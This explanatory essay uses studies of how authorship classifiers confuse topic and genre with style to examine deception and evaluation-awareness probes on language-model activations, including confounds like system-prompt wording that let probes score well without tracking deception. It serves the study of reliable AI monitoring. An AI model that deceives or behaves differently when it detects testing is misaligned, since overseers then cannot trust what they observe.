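# What authorship attribution's confusion of topic with style teaches about robust behavioral probes

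## What does identifying an author have in common with detecting deception in a language model?

Authorship identification, often called stylometry, is the task of working out who wrote a text from its style. It is an old method, used by historians, literary scholars and criminal investigators. A behavioral probe is a much newer tool. It is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing text to score what the model is doing, such as deceiving someone, or what the model takes its situation to be, such as a test. Both methods have the same weakness, because a classifier learns whatever separates the examples in its training data, and that may be something only correlated with the author or the deception.

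Authorship identification comes in two forms, attribution and verification. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) defines authorship attribution as picking the most plausible author of an anonymous text from a closed set of candidates. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. It suits cases where an investigator knows only some of the possible authors.

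The classic case of attribution is the Federalist papers, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to twelve of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, attributed all twelve to Madison by counting how often particular words appeared. The two men's writing was nearly identical on some measures, such as average sentence length (34.55 and 34.59 words). But Hamilton used *upon* about three times in a thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

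Mosteller and Wallace also recognized that topic can be mistaken for style. An essay on the armed forces will contain the word *war* far more often than an essay on voting, whoever wrote them. They called such words contextual and looked instead for words whose rate is "nearly invariant under change of topic."

They settled mostly on function words, which are the articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other small words that hold a sentence together. Every text has plenty of them, whatever its subject. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023; current text 2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics. When topic and genre were matched, the rates of 60 function words could tell two of the students apart 81.5% of the time.

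Another common feature is the character n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive characters. The word *using* contains three runs of three: *usi*, *sin* and *ing*. Counts of these runs reflect many of a writer's habits, including favorite tenses, punctuation and spellings like *organisation*, but they also reflect subject matter. Wang gives the example of a writer whose surviving texts are all about theater. That writer's profile will contain too many instances of *th*, so a classifier that uses it will tend to attribute anyone's text about theater or theory to that writer.

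In newer work, a neural network usually finds the features, turning each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for such models, describes the usual training method, which moves the vectors of texts by the same author closer together relative to those of texts by different authors. To verify authorship, an analyst then measures how close two vectors are. Nothing in this procedure defines style for the network, so if texts by the same author also tend to share a subject, grouping texts by subject will satisfy the training objective nearly as well as grouping them by style.

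General-purpose language models can now name authors without being trained to do so and without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Success depended on how familiar the model was with the person. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, identified none of the Reddit accounts that had no earlier activity in the forum being tested. The model's lack of exposure to those users would explain this result, but so would a tendency to recognize writers by their subject matter.

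Topic is what a text is about. Genre is the conventional form of a text, such as a review, an email or a novel. Biber and Conrad's linguistics textbook, *Register, Genre, and Style*, defines it by conventions of the complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes. Register is the way language varies with the situation and purpose of writing or speaking. Conversation is full of *I*, *you* and questions because two people are addressing each other, while news reports rarely use them. Writing style is how something is said rather than what is said. For Biber and Conrad, features of style don't serve a practical function as those of register do, but reflect aesthetic preferences associated with particular authors or periods.

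Style is hard to separate from register. Wang recounts the linguist Grieve's argument that stylometry works, but mostly detects authors using slightly different registers of the same language. His example is two columnists at one newspaper, one of whom argued by telling stories about past events while the other wrote dense exposition. Function-word counts easily told them apart, but that doesn't show the counts would still identify the storyteller in a piece of dense exposition.

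### How a probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe takes one such vector, **x**, and computes a weighted sum, *s* = **w** · **x** + *b*. A high *s* counts as evidence of the behavior. A researcher needs labeled examples to find the weights **w** and the offset *b*.

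Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a typical method for detecting deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They start with 306 true statements. Each appears twice, once under a system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) that describes the assistant as honest and once under one that describes it as deceptive. In both versions the assistant begins to state the same fact, and the text stops five words before the end, so the sentence could still finish truthfully or falsely. Bajwa and Poesio collect activations only over the words of the unfinished statement, because the system prompt says whether the assistant is honest or deceptive.

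Logistic regression then converts each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and adjusts **w** and *b* until the deceptive examples get high probabilities and the honest ones low, with a penalty on large weights. A cruder method that often does well too is to set **w** to the average activation for the deceptive examples minus the average for the honest ones. To score a new passage, the probe can score every token of the assistant's reply and average the results.

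The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two deceptive replies score 4 and 2, and two honest replies score 3 and 1. The deceptive reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare probes whose scores run on different scales, but even when it is high they still have to choose a threshold for raising an alarm.

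The words of the unfinished fact are identical in each training pair, so any difference in the activations has to come from the system prompt. That difference is meant to be an intention to deceive, but it might just as well be a trace of the word "deceptive" a few lines earlier. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when the system prompt alone predicts the label, a good score cannot show whether a probe tracks truth or the prompt.

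### Two authors and two topics

A feature like that prompt is a confound, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. A small example shows why training tends to favor confounds.

Author A has written 95 texts on sport and 5 on politics, while Author B has written 5 on sport and 95 on politics. One rule for telling them apart assigns every sport text to A and every politics text to B. Another uses a habit of style and is right 80% of the time on either topic, which is roughly what function words achieved with the Dutch students. Both rules can be tested on three collections: the original one, one where each author covers the two topics equally, and one where the authors' topic counts are swapped.

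| | Training mix (95/5) | Balanced topics (50/50) | Swapped topics (5/95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic rule | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Style rule | 80% | 80% | 80% |

On the 200 training texts, the topic rule makes 10 mistakes and the style rule makes 40. Training minimizes mistakes, so it selects the topic rule. The usual test on held-out texts won't expose the problem, because texts held out at random have the same mix of topics. In the swapped collection, the topic rule does far worse than guessing. Its AUROC would fall along with its accuracy, from 0.95 to 0.5 to 0.05.

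A classifier with access to both cues would use both, but adding style would not make it more accurate. Suppose the stylistic habit is equally common on either topic. The best weight for each cue is then the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(95/5) ≈ 2.94 for topic and ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 for style. Topic outweighs style whenever the two disagree, so the combined classifier gives the same answer as the topic rule on every text, and style affects only how confident the answer is. Two independent stylistic habits of that strength, even if they agreed with each other, would still be outweighed by topic, at 2.77 against 2.94, but three in agreement would outweigh it.

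So the rule that training produces depends on how each author's texts are split between the two topics. If each author had written 75 texts on the favorite topic and 25 on the other, the same training would have produced the style rule.

The move from the first collection to either of the others is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is later used on. The style rule still works after the shift because it is invariant to topic, meaning that its output stays the same when the topic changes and the author does not. Invariance lowers accuracy on the training mix by 15 points here, and it does not guarantee that a rule is useful, since a rule that always answers A is perfectly invariant but right only half the time.

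Image classifiers can make the same mistake. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) sorted handwritten digits into two classes and colored them red or green so that color mostly matched the class. Random errors in the labels limited a rule based on shape alone to 75% accuracy in both training and testing. A classifier trained in the ordinary way relied on color and failed when the link between color and class was reversed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced the problem to two yes-or-no cues, with color wrong in 10% of one training set and 20% of another, and shape wrong in 25% of both. After a reversal that made color wrong 90% of the time, the ordinarily trained classifier was also wrong 90% of the time.

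*Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on real prose. Its classifiers had to tell which of two English translations of the Bible a passage came from. One classifier trained on different passages from each translation, so it could use content to identify the translation. It scored 94.9% on test data arranged the same way, but only 55.3%, close to chance, on data where both translations supplied the same passages. A classifier trained on shared passages scored 87.4% on the first test and 86.7% on the second. It was less accurate than the first classifier when content identified the translation, but its accuracy barely dropped when content could not help.

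Liu and colleagues express the overlap in content as α = 1 − *I*(*C*;*S*)/*H*(*S*), where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the style label and *I*(*C*;*S*) is how much knowing the content reduces it. α ranges from 0, when content fully determines the label, to 1, when content gives no information about it. If we treat topic as content and author as style, α is about 0.29 for the sport and politics texts. It is the same for the swapped collection, because the formula measures how strongly topic and author are linked, but not which author goes with which topic. A classifier's accuracy can therefore fall from 95% to 5% between two collections that are equally confounded by this measure.

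### Matching the two problems

Probing a language model for a behavior such as deception has the same form as identifying an author. The behavior takes the place of the author, and prompt format, wording and writing style take the place of topic and genre. The probe problem most resembles attribution with two candidates.

| | Identifying an author | Probing for a behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Author A or author B | Deceptive or honest; test or real use |
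| Input | Word and character counts, or a learned vector | The model's activations |
| Signal | Writing style | The behavior itself |
| Likely confounds | Topic, genre, register | Prompt format, wording, topic, writing style |
| Revealing shift | The author takes up a new subject | The behavior turns up in a new kind of prompt |

The similarity is clearest in probes for test awareness. Researchers have trained them to distinguish benchmark questions, which come in rigid templates such as multiple choice, from ordinary chat messages, which do not. Template and test are therefore correlated in the training data, as sport and author A are. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tries to separate the two by adding the missing combinations, tests in casual form and everyday requests in benchmark form. Altakrori and colleagues do something similar with newspaper columnists, swapping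 the topics of two groups of authors between training and testing.

The confounds arise differently in the two fields. Columnists or their editors choose the subjects, and an analyst has to work with the texts that survive. Probe researchers mostly write or generate their own training examples, so they often introduce the confound themselves, but they are also in a better position to remove it.

The bigger difference is that writing style is the signal in authorship attribution but usually a nuisance for a probe, since a lie should get the same score whether it is told in formal prose or in slang. Some behaviors, however, consist partly in a manner of speaking. For example, it is hard to say what would remain of flattery without the flattering phrases.

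Because of this reversal, authorship methods cannot be applied to probes unchanged. Masking, for example, replaces words that may reveal the topic with neutral symbols but keeps function words and punctuation, which carry the author's habits. A probe trained on masked text could still rely on all those stylistic cues. Style augmentation, which adds copies of the training examples in several writing styles with the labels unchanged, is sensible to try on a probe but would destroy the evidence needed to identify an author.

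Authorship labels are also better defined than deception labels. Either Madison wrote an essay or he did not, even if nobody can now prove it. When a language model plays a conspiracy theorist and asserts that the Moon landing was staged, it is less obvious whether it is lying or acting. Von Klinski and colleagues call it a lie because the statement contradicts the model's answers in its default role as an assistant, but someone else could reasonably call it a performance. If a probe gives such a statement a low score, it may have followed a confound, or its training data may have used a different definition of deception, and a researcher cannot tell which from the score alone.

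## How was it shown that authorship classifiers read topic and genre?

To find out whether a classifier relies on style or topic, a researcher needs texts in which the two vary separately. For *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution* (2007), Mikros and Argiri collected 200 articles by two Greek newspaper writers, Dimitris Maronitis and Pantelis Boukalas, with 50 by each writer on culture and 50 by each on politics.

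A classifier used 68 features that researchers commonly treated as independent of topic: the rates of 32 letters and ten frequent function words, and measures of word length, sentence length and vocabulary variety. For each of the 200 articles, it trained on the other 199 and then predicted the author, and it was right 96% of the time. But a classifier using the same features also identified the topic 79.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

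Topic could not have helped the classifier distinguish the authors here, because both wrote equally often on each topic. In a collection where Boukalas wrote mostly about politics, however, features like these would partly identify him by his subject.

Mikros and Argiri then tested whether each of the 68 features differed between the authors and between the topics. They found that 25 differed significantly between culture and politics, where chance alone would produce three or four. These included four of the ten function words (the Greek for *to*, *will*, *don't* and *that*), even though Mosteller and Wallace had relied on function words to avoid confusing topic with style.

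The problem with sentence length was harder to spot with a simple check, because the average barely differed between the topics. But Boukalas wrote longer sentences than Maronitis about culture and shorter ones about politics, so a rule learned from the culture articles would pick the wrong author for the politics articles.

When Mikros and Argiri kept only the 22 features that separated the authors without separating the two topics, topic identification dropped to 49% and author identification only to 93%. But they chose those features using the same 200 articles on which they tested them, so the features were bound to be bad at distinguishing these two topics. They might still distinguish other topics, such as sport and science. Mikros and Argiri expected the links between letters and topics to differ unpredictably from one collection to the next.

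### New topics and new genres

A more demanding test evaluates the classifier on a topic missing from its training data. Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin (2009), in *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples*, collected about 22,000 words from each of 21 students, who covered six topics in each of six genres. The topics were controversies such as the Iraq war and the legalization of marijuana. Four genres were written (emails, essays, blogs and chat) and two were transcribed speech (interviews and group discussions). Later researchers call this collection the CMCC corpus.

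The best set of features combined counts of 659 very common words with 88 measures from a program that sorts words into categories such as emotion and negation. After training on five topics, the classifier identified which student wrote a text on the sixth topic 94% of the time. When it was trained on five genres and tested on the sixth, its accuracy was 82%. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

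Every student wrote in every genre, so the classifier could not have learned to identify students by genre. It scored lower on a new genre because some of the habits that identify a student in one genre are absent or different in another.

A classifier's accuracy on a new genre depends on which genres it trained on. The classifier identified all 21 students from their interviews when it had trained on the other five genres, including group discussions, the only other spoken genre. Without the discussions, its accuracy on interviews fell to 29%. The discussions were long, so part of that drop may come from having less training text. But in a separate test with a shorter word list, classifiers trained on a single written genre averaged 36% on other written genres and 6% on speech.

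Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues also found that a few topic words can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on a new topic. With the shorter word list, accuracy averaged 87%. Adding counts of five words, *catholic*, *church*, *marijuana*, *marriage* and *school*, reduced this to 65%. On the marijuana topic, accuracy fell from 95% to 29%, and leaving out the word *marijuana* brought it back to 90%.

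Researchers traced such failures to words that are rare in the training texts but common in the test texts. Suppose one student happens to mention marijuana while discussing privacy. The classifier learns to associate the word with that student and then attributes other students' texts about marijuana to the same person.

In ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test texts covered the same six topics, those five words had raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, so a researcher who ran only that test would have kept them.

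These results come from undergraduates answering set questions. Later work adds less independent support than it might seem to because, as Wang points out, three of the most cited studies of topic in attribution, including this one, analyze the same student texts.

### Swapping the authors' subjects

Outside experiments, authors seldom cover every topic equally. In *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020) went to the opposite extreme, using fan fiction, stories that fans write about the characters and settings of an existing work. The stories based on one work, such as Harry Potter, make up a fandom.

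In each trial, one author's training texts all came from one fandom and the other author's all came from another. The usual test kept each author in the same fandom, while the swapped test used texts each author had written in the other's fandom, as in the earlier example of sport and politics. Each author's training text totaled 100,000 words, split into 500-word pieces, and no story appeared in both training and testing. The experiment covered at least ten pairs of fandoms.

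Bischoff and colleagues trained three standard learning methods on the same features, counts of three-character sequences. They also tried one of the methods, the support vector machine, with masking, which replaces less common words with asterisks. In a separate experiment, both authors wrote in both training fandoms, and the test stories came from a third fandom. The table gives the average accuracy.

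| Method | One fandom per author, usual test | One fandom per author, swapped test | Two fandoms per author, tested on a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 44.6% | 91.7% |
| Random forest | 97.4% | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| Support vector machine | 98.9% | 67.4% | 92.6% |
| Support vector machine with masking | 97.2% | 90.1% | 94.8% |

The classifiers may have learned something about the authors' style even though their swapped scores were close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between two candidates. A classifier that used only the fandom would get nearly every swapped story wrong, like the topic rule that scored 5% in the earlier example. If fandom decided about half of the cases and style the other half, the score would also be near 50%.

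The last column supports this. Naive Bayes lost 55.4 points in the swap, but with the same features it was 91.7% accurate on a fandom absent from its training data, once that data no longer tied each author to one fandom. So the features contained plenty of information about style. This is encouraging for training on varied data, since two fandoms were enough for the classifier to work on a third. However, the third was still amateur fiction from the same website, a much smaller change than going from a story to an email.

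Masking reduced the support vector machine's loss from 31.5 points to 7.1. Bischoff and colleagues then added a few reverse examples, giving each author 600 training pieces from the main fandom and 10 from the other one. The loss fell to 15.4 points without masking and to between 3.6 and 3.9 with it, depending on the masking method. This training set was also three times as large, so the reverse examples may not explain all of the improvement.

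Naive Bayes hardly benefited and still lost 48.5 points, probably because it averages over all of an author's text, and 10 pieces out of 610 barely change the average. A support vector machine places its boundary using the examples hardest to classify, so a few exceptions can move it a long way. Whether a small number of counterexamples will fix a confound depends on the learning method as well as the data.

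A classifier that loses little accuracy in the swap can also be less accurate than another that loses just as much. Bischoff and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the author while making the fandom hard to recover. Its accuracy fell only 3.9 points in the swap, from 90.8% to 86.9%. A masked support vector machine lost the same amount but ended at 94.1%.

Fandoms differ in their storytelling conventions as well as in topical details such as names and places, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the drop in performance.

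### Weakening the link step by step

Translations of one book allow finer control because they present the same content in different styles. Liu and colleagues used Bible translations to vary how strongly content predicted the label. They mainly compared the American Standard Version with the Darby translation, both divided into five-verse passages. They excluded near-duplicates and translations with conspicuously archaic or simplified language, so that the remaining differences would be subtle but real.

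Liu and colleagues also built four training sets that fell between the two described earlier, one with no passages in common and one with every passage in common. They trained a classifier on each of the six sets by adjusting all the parameters of RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. The table gives accuracy on new passages, averaged over three runs.

| Training passages common to both translations | Tested with the same share in common | Tested with all passages in common |
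|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 40% | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 60% | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 80% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 100% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The usual held-out test would give a researcher the first column of scores, which ranks the classifiers in almost exactly the wrong order. The link does not have to disappear completely for a classifier to improve. Sharing 20% of the passages added ten points to the score on common content, and sharing 80% worked as well as sharing all of them.

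Content could help the classifier even though no test passage had appeared in training. Liu and colleagues divided the unshared passages between the two translations in sequence. If that sequence followed the order of the Bible, one translation supplied the first half and the other the second half. A new passage about Moses would then suggest the first translation, and one about Paul the second.

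We can check this explanation against the tests in which only some passages were shared, using a rule that assigns the first half of the Bible to one translation and the second half to the other. As more test passages are shared, fewer unshared ones are needed, and the dividing point between the two translations' blocks moves toward the start of the Bible. The rule should then score 80%, 60% and 50% when the translations share 20%, 40% and 60% of the test passages. The classifier trained without shared passages scored 82.2%, 63.8% and 56.2%. If sharing had only weakened the link between position and translation, without moving the dividing point, the rule would still have scored 70% in the last of these tests. The intermediate tests therefore seem to have changed both the strength of the link and the dividing point, so the tests with no shared passages and with all passages shared are safer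 evidence.

Classifiers can still learn some style under a perfect confound. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to five translations. Classifiers trained without shared passages still lost a lot of accuracy on common content, but they scored 68.8% with three translations and 52.1% with five, where guessing would give 33% and 20%. The third translation was the World English Bible, whose modern wording probably made it easier to recognize. These results fit the sport and politics example, where enough stylistic evidence could outweigh topic.

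Liu and colleagues also looked inside the trained classifiers. They took the vectors a classifier computed for the same passages in two translations, and fitted a linear map to each translation's vectors to bring matching passages close together. This correctly matched over 70% of passages when the classifier had trained without shared content, but under 10% when all its training content was shared. At the start of training, matching was about equally easy for all the classifiers. The classifiers for which content wasn't useful then gradually lost information about it.

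Training a behavioral probe cannot make content fade in this way, because it leaves the language model unchanged. Any content in the activations stays available to the probe.

The experiment is well controlled but narrow. Translators of a sacred text may not differ from one another in the same ways as ordinary authors, and Liu and colleagues tested only one model. They also removed the link between content and label but did not reverse it, so results worse than 55.3% are possible.

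### Is an author's style really a register?

These experiments treat topic and genre as interference that obscures an author's style. Grieve (2023) challenges this assumption in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, with the argument about register mentioned earlier. If he is right, an author's style may not be fully separable from the situation they are writing in.

His argument starts from how linguists explain differences between people. Studies of dialect look at choices between equivalent forms, such as *trunk* and *boot*. Stylometry instead counts how often a word occurs among all words, and a word like *the* has no obvious equivalent. Research on register does explain such counts. For example, someone recounting past events needs past-tense verbs and words like *he* and *she*.

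Grieve's example compares two *Daily Telegraph* columnists from similar backgrounds, William Hague and Charles Moore. He analyzed 130 opinion columns by each, first using the rates of 50 function words and then using 66 grammatical features from register research, such as past tense and ways of modifying nouns. In each analysis, he looked for the main pattern of variation among the columns without using the authors' names.

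Both patterns separated the two men, with 91% to 97% of each man's columns on his side. The scores from the two analyses had a correlation of 0.90 in absolute value. Moore's storytelling columns had more *was*, *he* and *she*, while Hague's expository columns had more *be*, *to* and *will*.

The correlation is somewhat expected because the two analyses count some of the same words. *He* and *she*, for example, are function words in one and third-person pronouns in the other. Still, the grammatical analysis gives a sensible reason for the difference, which a list of word counts would not.

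Whether that difference counts as register depends partly on the definition. Biber and Conrad tie register to the situation, and Hague and Moore wrote in the same situation. Many people would call a lasting preference for stories over exposition a style. The newspaper columns Grieve studied cannot show whether Moore would keep that preference in a speech or a private letter, and Grieve says that variation within individual authors still needs study.

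In the student corpus, accuracy of 82% on a new genre means that some habits persist from one situation to another. But the classifiers nearly failed between writing and speech, as Grieve's account would predict. Wang reports a similar failure for nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese. Classifiers trained on the classical texts performed close to chance on the vernacular ones.

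Even the 82% is compatible with Grieve's view, because a student who likes telling stories may tell them in both emails and essays. The fan-fiction experiment has the same limitation. Switching fandoms changes the characters and setting, but an author who prefers dialogue to description can favor it in either fandom.

The Bible translations are harder for Grieve to explain. A translator cannot turn a list of laws into a story, yet a classifier could tell two translations of the same passages apart 86.7% of the time. Wording alone can therefore separate texts with the same content and purpose. Wang describes related evidence from Barlow and Nini, who had 18 people summarize the same text twice, thirty days apart. Every writer repeated at least one run of seven to nine characters that nobody else used.

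The columns Grieve studied contain a cue of this sort. Moore used *which* as a relative pronoun 66 times and Hague only 9 times, and Grieve acknowledges that dialect may explain the difference. We don't know how much ordinary attribution depends on such cues, because people writing freely choose what to say as well as how to say it. If attribution depends mostly on register, a method that removes everything tied to the situation will also remove much of what identifies the author.

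Researchers could test this directly by having Moore write dense exposition and Hague tell stories. If Grieve is right, using counts of *was* and *he* to identify the author would then give the wrong answer, though Moore's frequent use of *which* might still identify him.

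## How do cross-topic tests work, and why do some still leak topic?

Researchers can rarely ask columnists to write new articles in a different way, so they usually work with existing texts. Whether a test exposes a model's reliance on topic therefore depends on which texts they train it on and which they hold back.

The usual procedure is ten-fold cross-validation. A researcher randomly splits the texts into ten parts, trains a classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. As in the sport and politics example, testing on randomly chosen texts doesn't reveal whether the classifier relies on topic.

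### Leaving out one topic

*Author Attribution Evaluation with Novel Topic Cross-Validation* (Schein, Caver and colleagues, 2010) proposed testing on a topic missing from the training data, as Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues had done with their students' texts. The method leaves out each topic in turn, and topics with more texts count more in the average.

They tried both procedures on *New York Times* articles, using the newspaper's topic labels. With 15 writers and 23 topics, a classifier that counted words was 98.4% accurate in ordinary cross-validation but 72.7% on missing topics. With only two writers, the critics Jennifer Dunning and Stephen Holden, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 69.5%.

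Of Dunning's 1,500 articles, 1,467 were about dance, while Holden's 1,500 were split almost equally between music, film and theater. On topics missing from the training texts, the classifier recognized over 98% of Dunning's articles on average, so nearly all of its mistakes must have been Holden's articles attributed to Dunning. This may be because dance reviews also discuss music and staging. Without Holden's music reviews, much of the musical vocabulary left in the training texts would have been Dunning's.

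Topic may not explain the whole drop, because leaving out a topic also changes how much training text each author has. With dance left out, Dunning had 33 training articles and Holden had 1,494. Schein and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the two procedures directly and recommend using missing topics to compare methods.

Even that comparison needs many topics, because the standard error of the average is roughly the spread of scores across topics divided by the square root of the number of topics. The standard error was 17 points in the small collection, which had four topics, and 3.4 points in the large one, which had 23. Schein and colleagues calculated that a 7-point improvement would be statistically significant in the large collection, but a 20-point improvement would not be in the small one.

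Leaving out every article with a given topic label may also leave closely related articles in the training data. In the larger collection, the classifier identified the author of every food article, though it had been trained on none with that label. But one writer wrote all the food articles and also every article about restaurants and cookbooks. Schein and colleagues suggest that such writers may be easy to recognize on any topic, but culinary vocabulary would have been enough to identify this one.

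### Separating topic errors from style errors

A drop in accuracy on a new topic doesn't show what caused the mistakes. Topic words may have misled the classifier, or its features may have captured too little of each author's style. The topic confusion task of Altakrori and colleagues distinguishes these causes by swapping the topics of two groups of authors. Here is a version with four authors:

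| Author | Training topic | Test topic | Same-group error | Cross-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sport | Politics | B | C or D |
| B | Sport | Politics | A | C or D |
| C | Politics | Sport | D | A or B |
| D | Politics | Sport | C | A or B |

Suppose the classifier attributes A's politics text to the wrong author. If it chooses B, topic is an unlikely explanation, since B's training texts, like A's, were about sport. If it chooses C or D, it may have relied on topic, because those two wrote all the politics texts in training. A classifier that used only topic would make only this second kind of error.

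Altakrori and colleagues ran the task on an extended version of the Guardian corpus, a set of opinion articles by 13 columnists at the British newspaper. The articles cover four topics: politics, society, UK and world. Each trial used twelve of the columnists, six in each group, and swapped two of the topics. The researchers used the other two topics to tune the classifier and averaged the results over 100 random arrangements.

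Topic doesn't cause every cross-group error. For any test text, five of the eleven wrong authors are in the same group as the right one and six are in the other group. If a classifier's mistakes about style were spread evenly over the wrong authors, it would make 1.2 cross-group errors for every same-group error. The fourth column of numbers below therefore subtracts 1.2 times the same-group errors from the cross-group errors to estimate roughly how many are due to topic. The last column gives accuracy in the usual cross-topic test, where all the authors are tested on topics missing from the training data.

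| Features or model | Correct | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors | Cross-group errors beyond chance | Accuracy in usual cross-topic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 stylistic measures | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 2.4% | 61.2% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 2.8% | 71.0% |
| Both of the above | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% | 2.0% | 79.2% |
| Character n-grams | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 15.0% | 77.3% |
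| Word n-grams | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 20.1% | 77.7% |
| BERT, one model per author | 52.1% | 8.4% | 39.6% | 29.5% | 71.1% |

Part-of-speech sequences record only patterns such as an adjective followed by a noun. In the usual test they did as well as BERT, a language model from 2018, but the swap misled BERT far more often. The stylistic measures and the word n-grams were about equally accurate after the swap but made different errors. The stylistic measures often confused authors whose training texts shared a topic, while the word n-grams mostly chose an author from the wrong group, whose training texts matched the topic of the test text.

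Word n-grams still beat the stylistic measures by more than 16 points in the usual test. They contain a lot of information about authors as well as topics, and a new topic lowers accuracy less than one the classifier associates with another author. Authors seldom trade topics in real life, so the swap test is better for diagnosing a classifier than for predicting its accuracy in use.

The test also depends on its topic labels. An article about the British government could appear under either politics or UK. Some of the 100 arrangements may therefore have swapped one topic for a similar one, so the table may underestimate the effect of topic.

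### The PAN competitions

PAN is a series of competitions in which organizers supply data and research teams submit programs to analyze it. From 2018 to 2021, its cross-domain tasks used fan fiction and treated each fandom as a domain. The organizers described a fandom as roughly a mixture of topic and literary genre. Fan fiction was convenient because it is plentiful and labeled by fandom, and many of its authors write in several fandoms.

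The 2020 task was to verify whether the same author wrote both stories in a pair, and the two stories always came from different fandoms. All the authors and fandoms in the test had also appeared in the training data. *Deep Bayes Factor Scoring for Authorship Verification* (Boenninghoff, Rupp and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning system, which reached an AUROC of 0.97.

The 2021 test contained only authors and fandoms absent from the training data. The best AUROC rose to 0.99, even though this test should have been harder. *O2D2* (Boenninghoff, Nickel and Kolossa, 2021) describes the system that achieved this score, an improved version of the earlier winner with an added detector for pairs too unlike the training data to decide. *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (Brad, Manolache and colleagues, 2021) uses a different split of the 2020 data and shows that,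 as expected, neural models scored considerably better on familiar authors and fandoms than on new ones.

According to Wang, the organizers warned a year later that scores like these "may have given the false impression" that verification was almost solved. All the texts were one kind of amateur fiction. The organizers had also found that pairs of stories by the same author were more alike in topic than pairs by different authors. Stories that the programs wrongly attributed to the same author tended to be on similar topics.

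Unseen fandoms cannot prevent this, because a verification program can learn a rule about topic that applies to any subject. In attribution, a program might learn that the word *wizard* points to a particular author, which is useless in stories without wizards. In verification, it might learn that stories with similar subjects usually have the same author, and that rule works just as well on subjects it has never seen. An author who writes about one team of superheroes may well choose another team next, while a story by a random other author is more likely to be about something else.

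PAN's 2022 and 2023 tasks compared texts by 112 people across genres such as essays, emails, text messages and business memos, and the 2023 task added speech. Wang reports that one 2023 entry scored an AUROC of only 0.53 on the official test. PAN then replaced this kind of verification with tasks on detecting AI-generated text and finding changes of author within a document. The field therefore lost its main shared test of verification just as learned author vectors were becoming the usual method.

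### Measuring topic leakage

*Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) audits the PAN fan-fiction data, which has about 4,000 fandoms. It defines topic leakage as topic information that test texts unintentionally share with training texts, even though their topic labels differ.

To measure it, they used SentenceBERT, a language model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of all the stories in each fandom and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. When sets of fandoms were chosen at random, *X-Men: Evolution* could be in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data, even though their similarity was 0.971. *Star Wars* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* had a similarity of 0.961.

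Their remedy, Heterogeneity-Informed Topic Sampling (HITS), builds a smaller collection of dissimilar fandoms. It starts with the fandom that is least similar, on average, to all the others. It then gives each remaining fandom a leakage score, which is its average similarity to the fandoms already selected multiplied by its highest similarity to any one of them. HITS adds the fandom with the lowest score, then recalculates the scores and repeats until the collection reaches a chosen size.

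Suppose HITS has already selected two fandoms. One candidate has a similarity of 0.80 to both, so its score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Another has similarities of 0.95 and 0.60. Its average similarity is lower, at 0.775, but its score is higher, at 0.775 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74. HITS selects the first candidate because it has the lower score. Using the average alone would have selected the second, which is nearly a duplicate of a fandom already selected.

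Sawatphol and colleagues compared a HITS collection of 70 fandoms with five random collections of the same size. They divided each collection into ten groups of fandoms and tested on one group at a time. HITS lowered the average similarity between training and test fandoms from 0.841 to 0.775. Some fandoms were still similar. *Girl Meets World* and *One Tree Hill*, both American television series about young people, scored 0.872.

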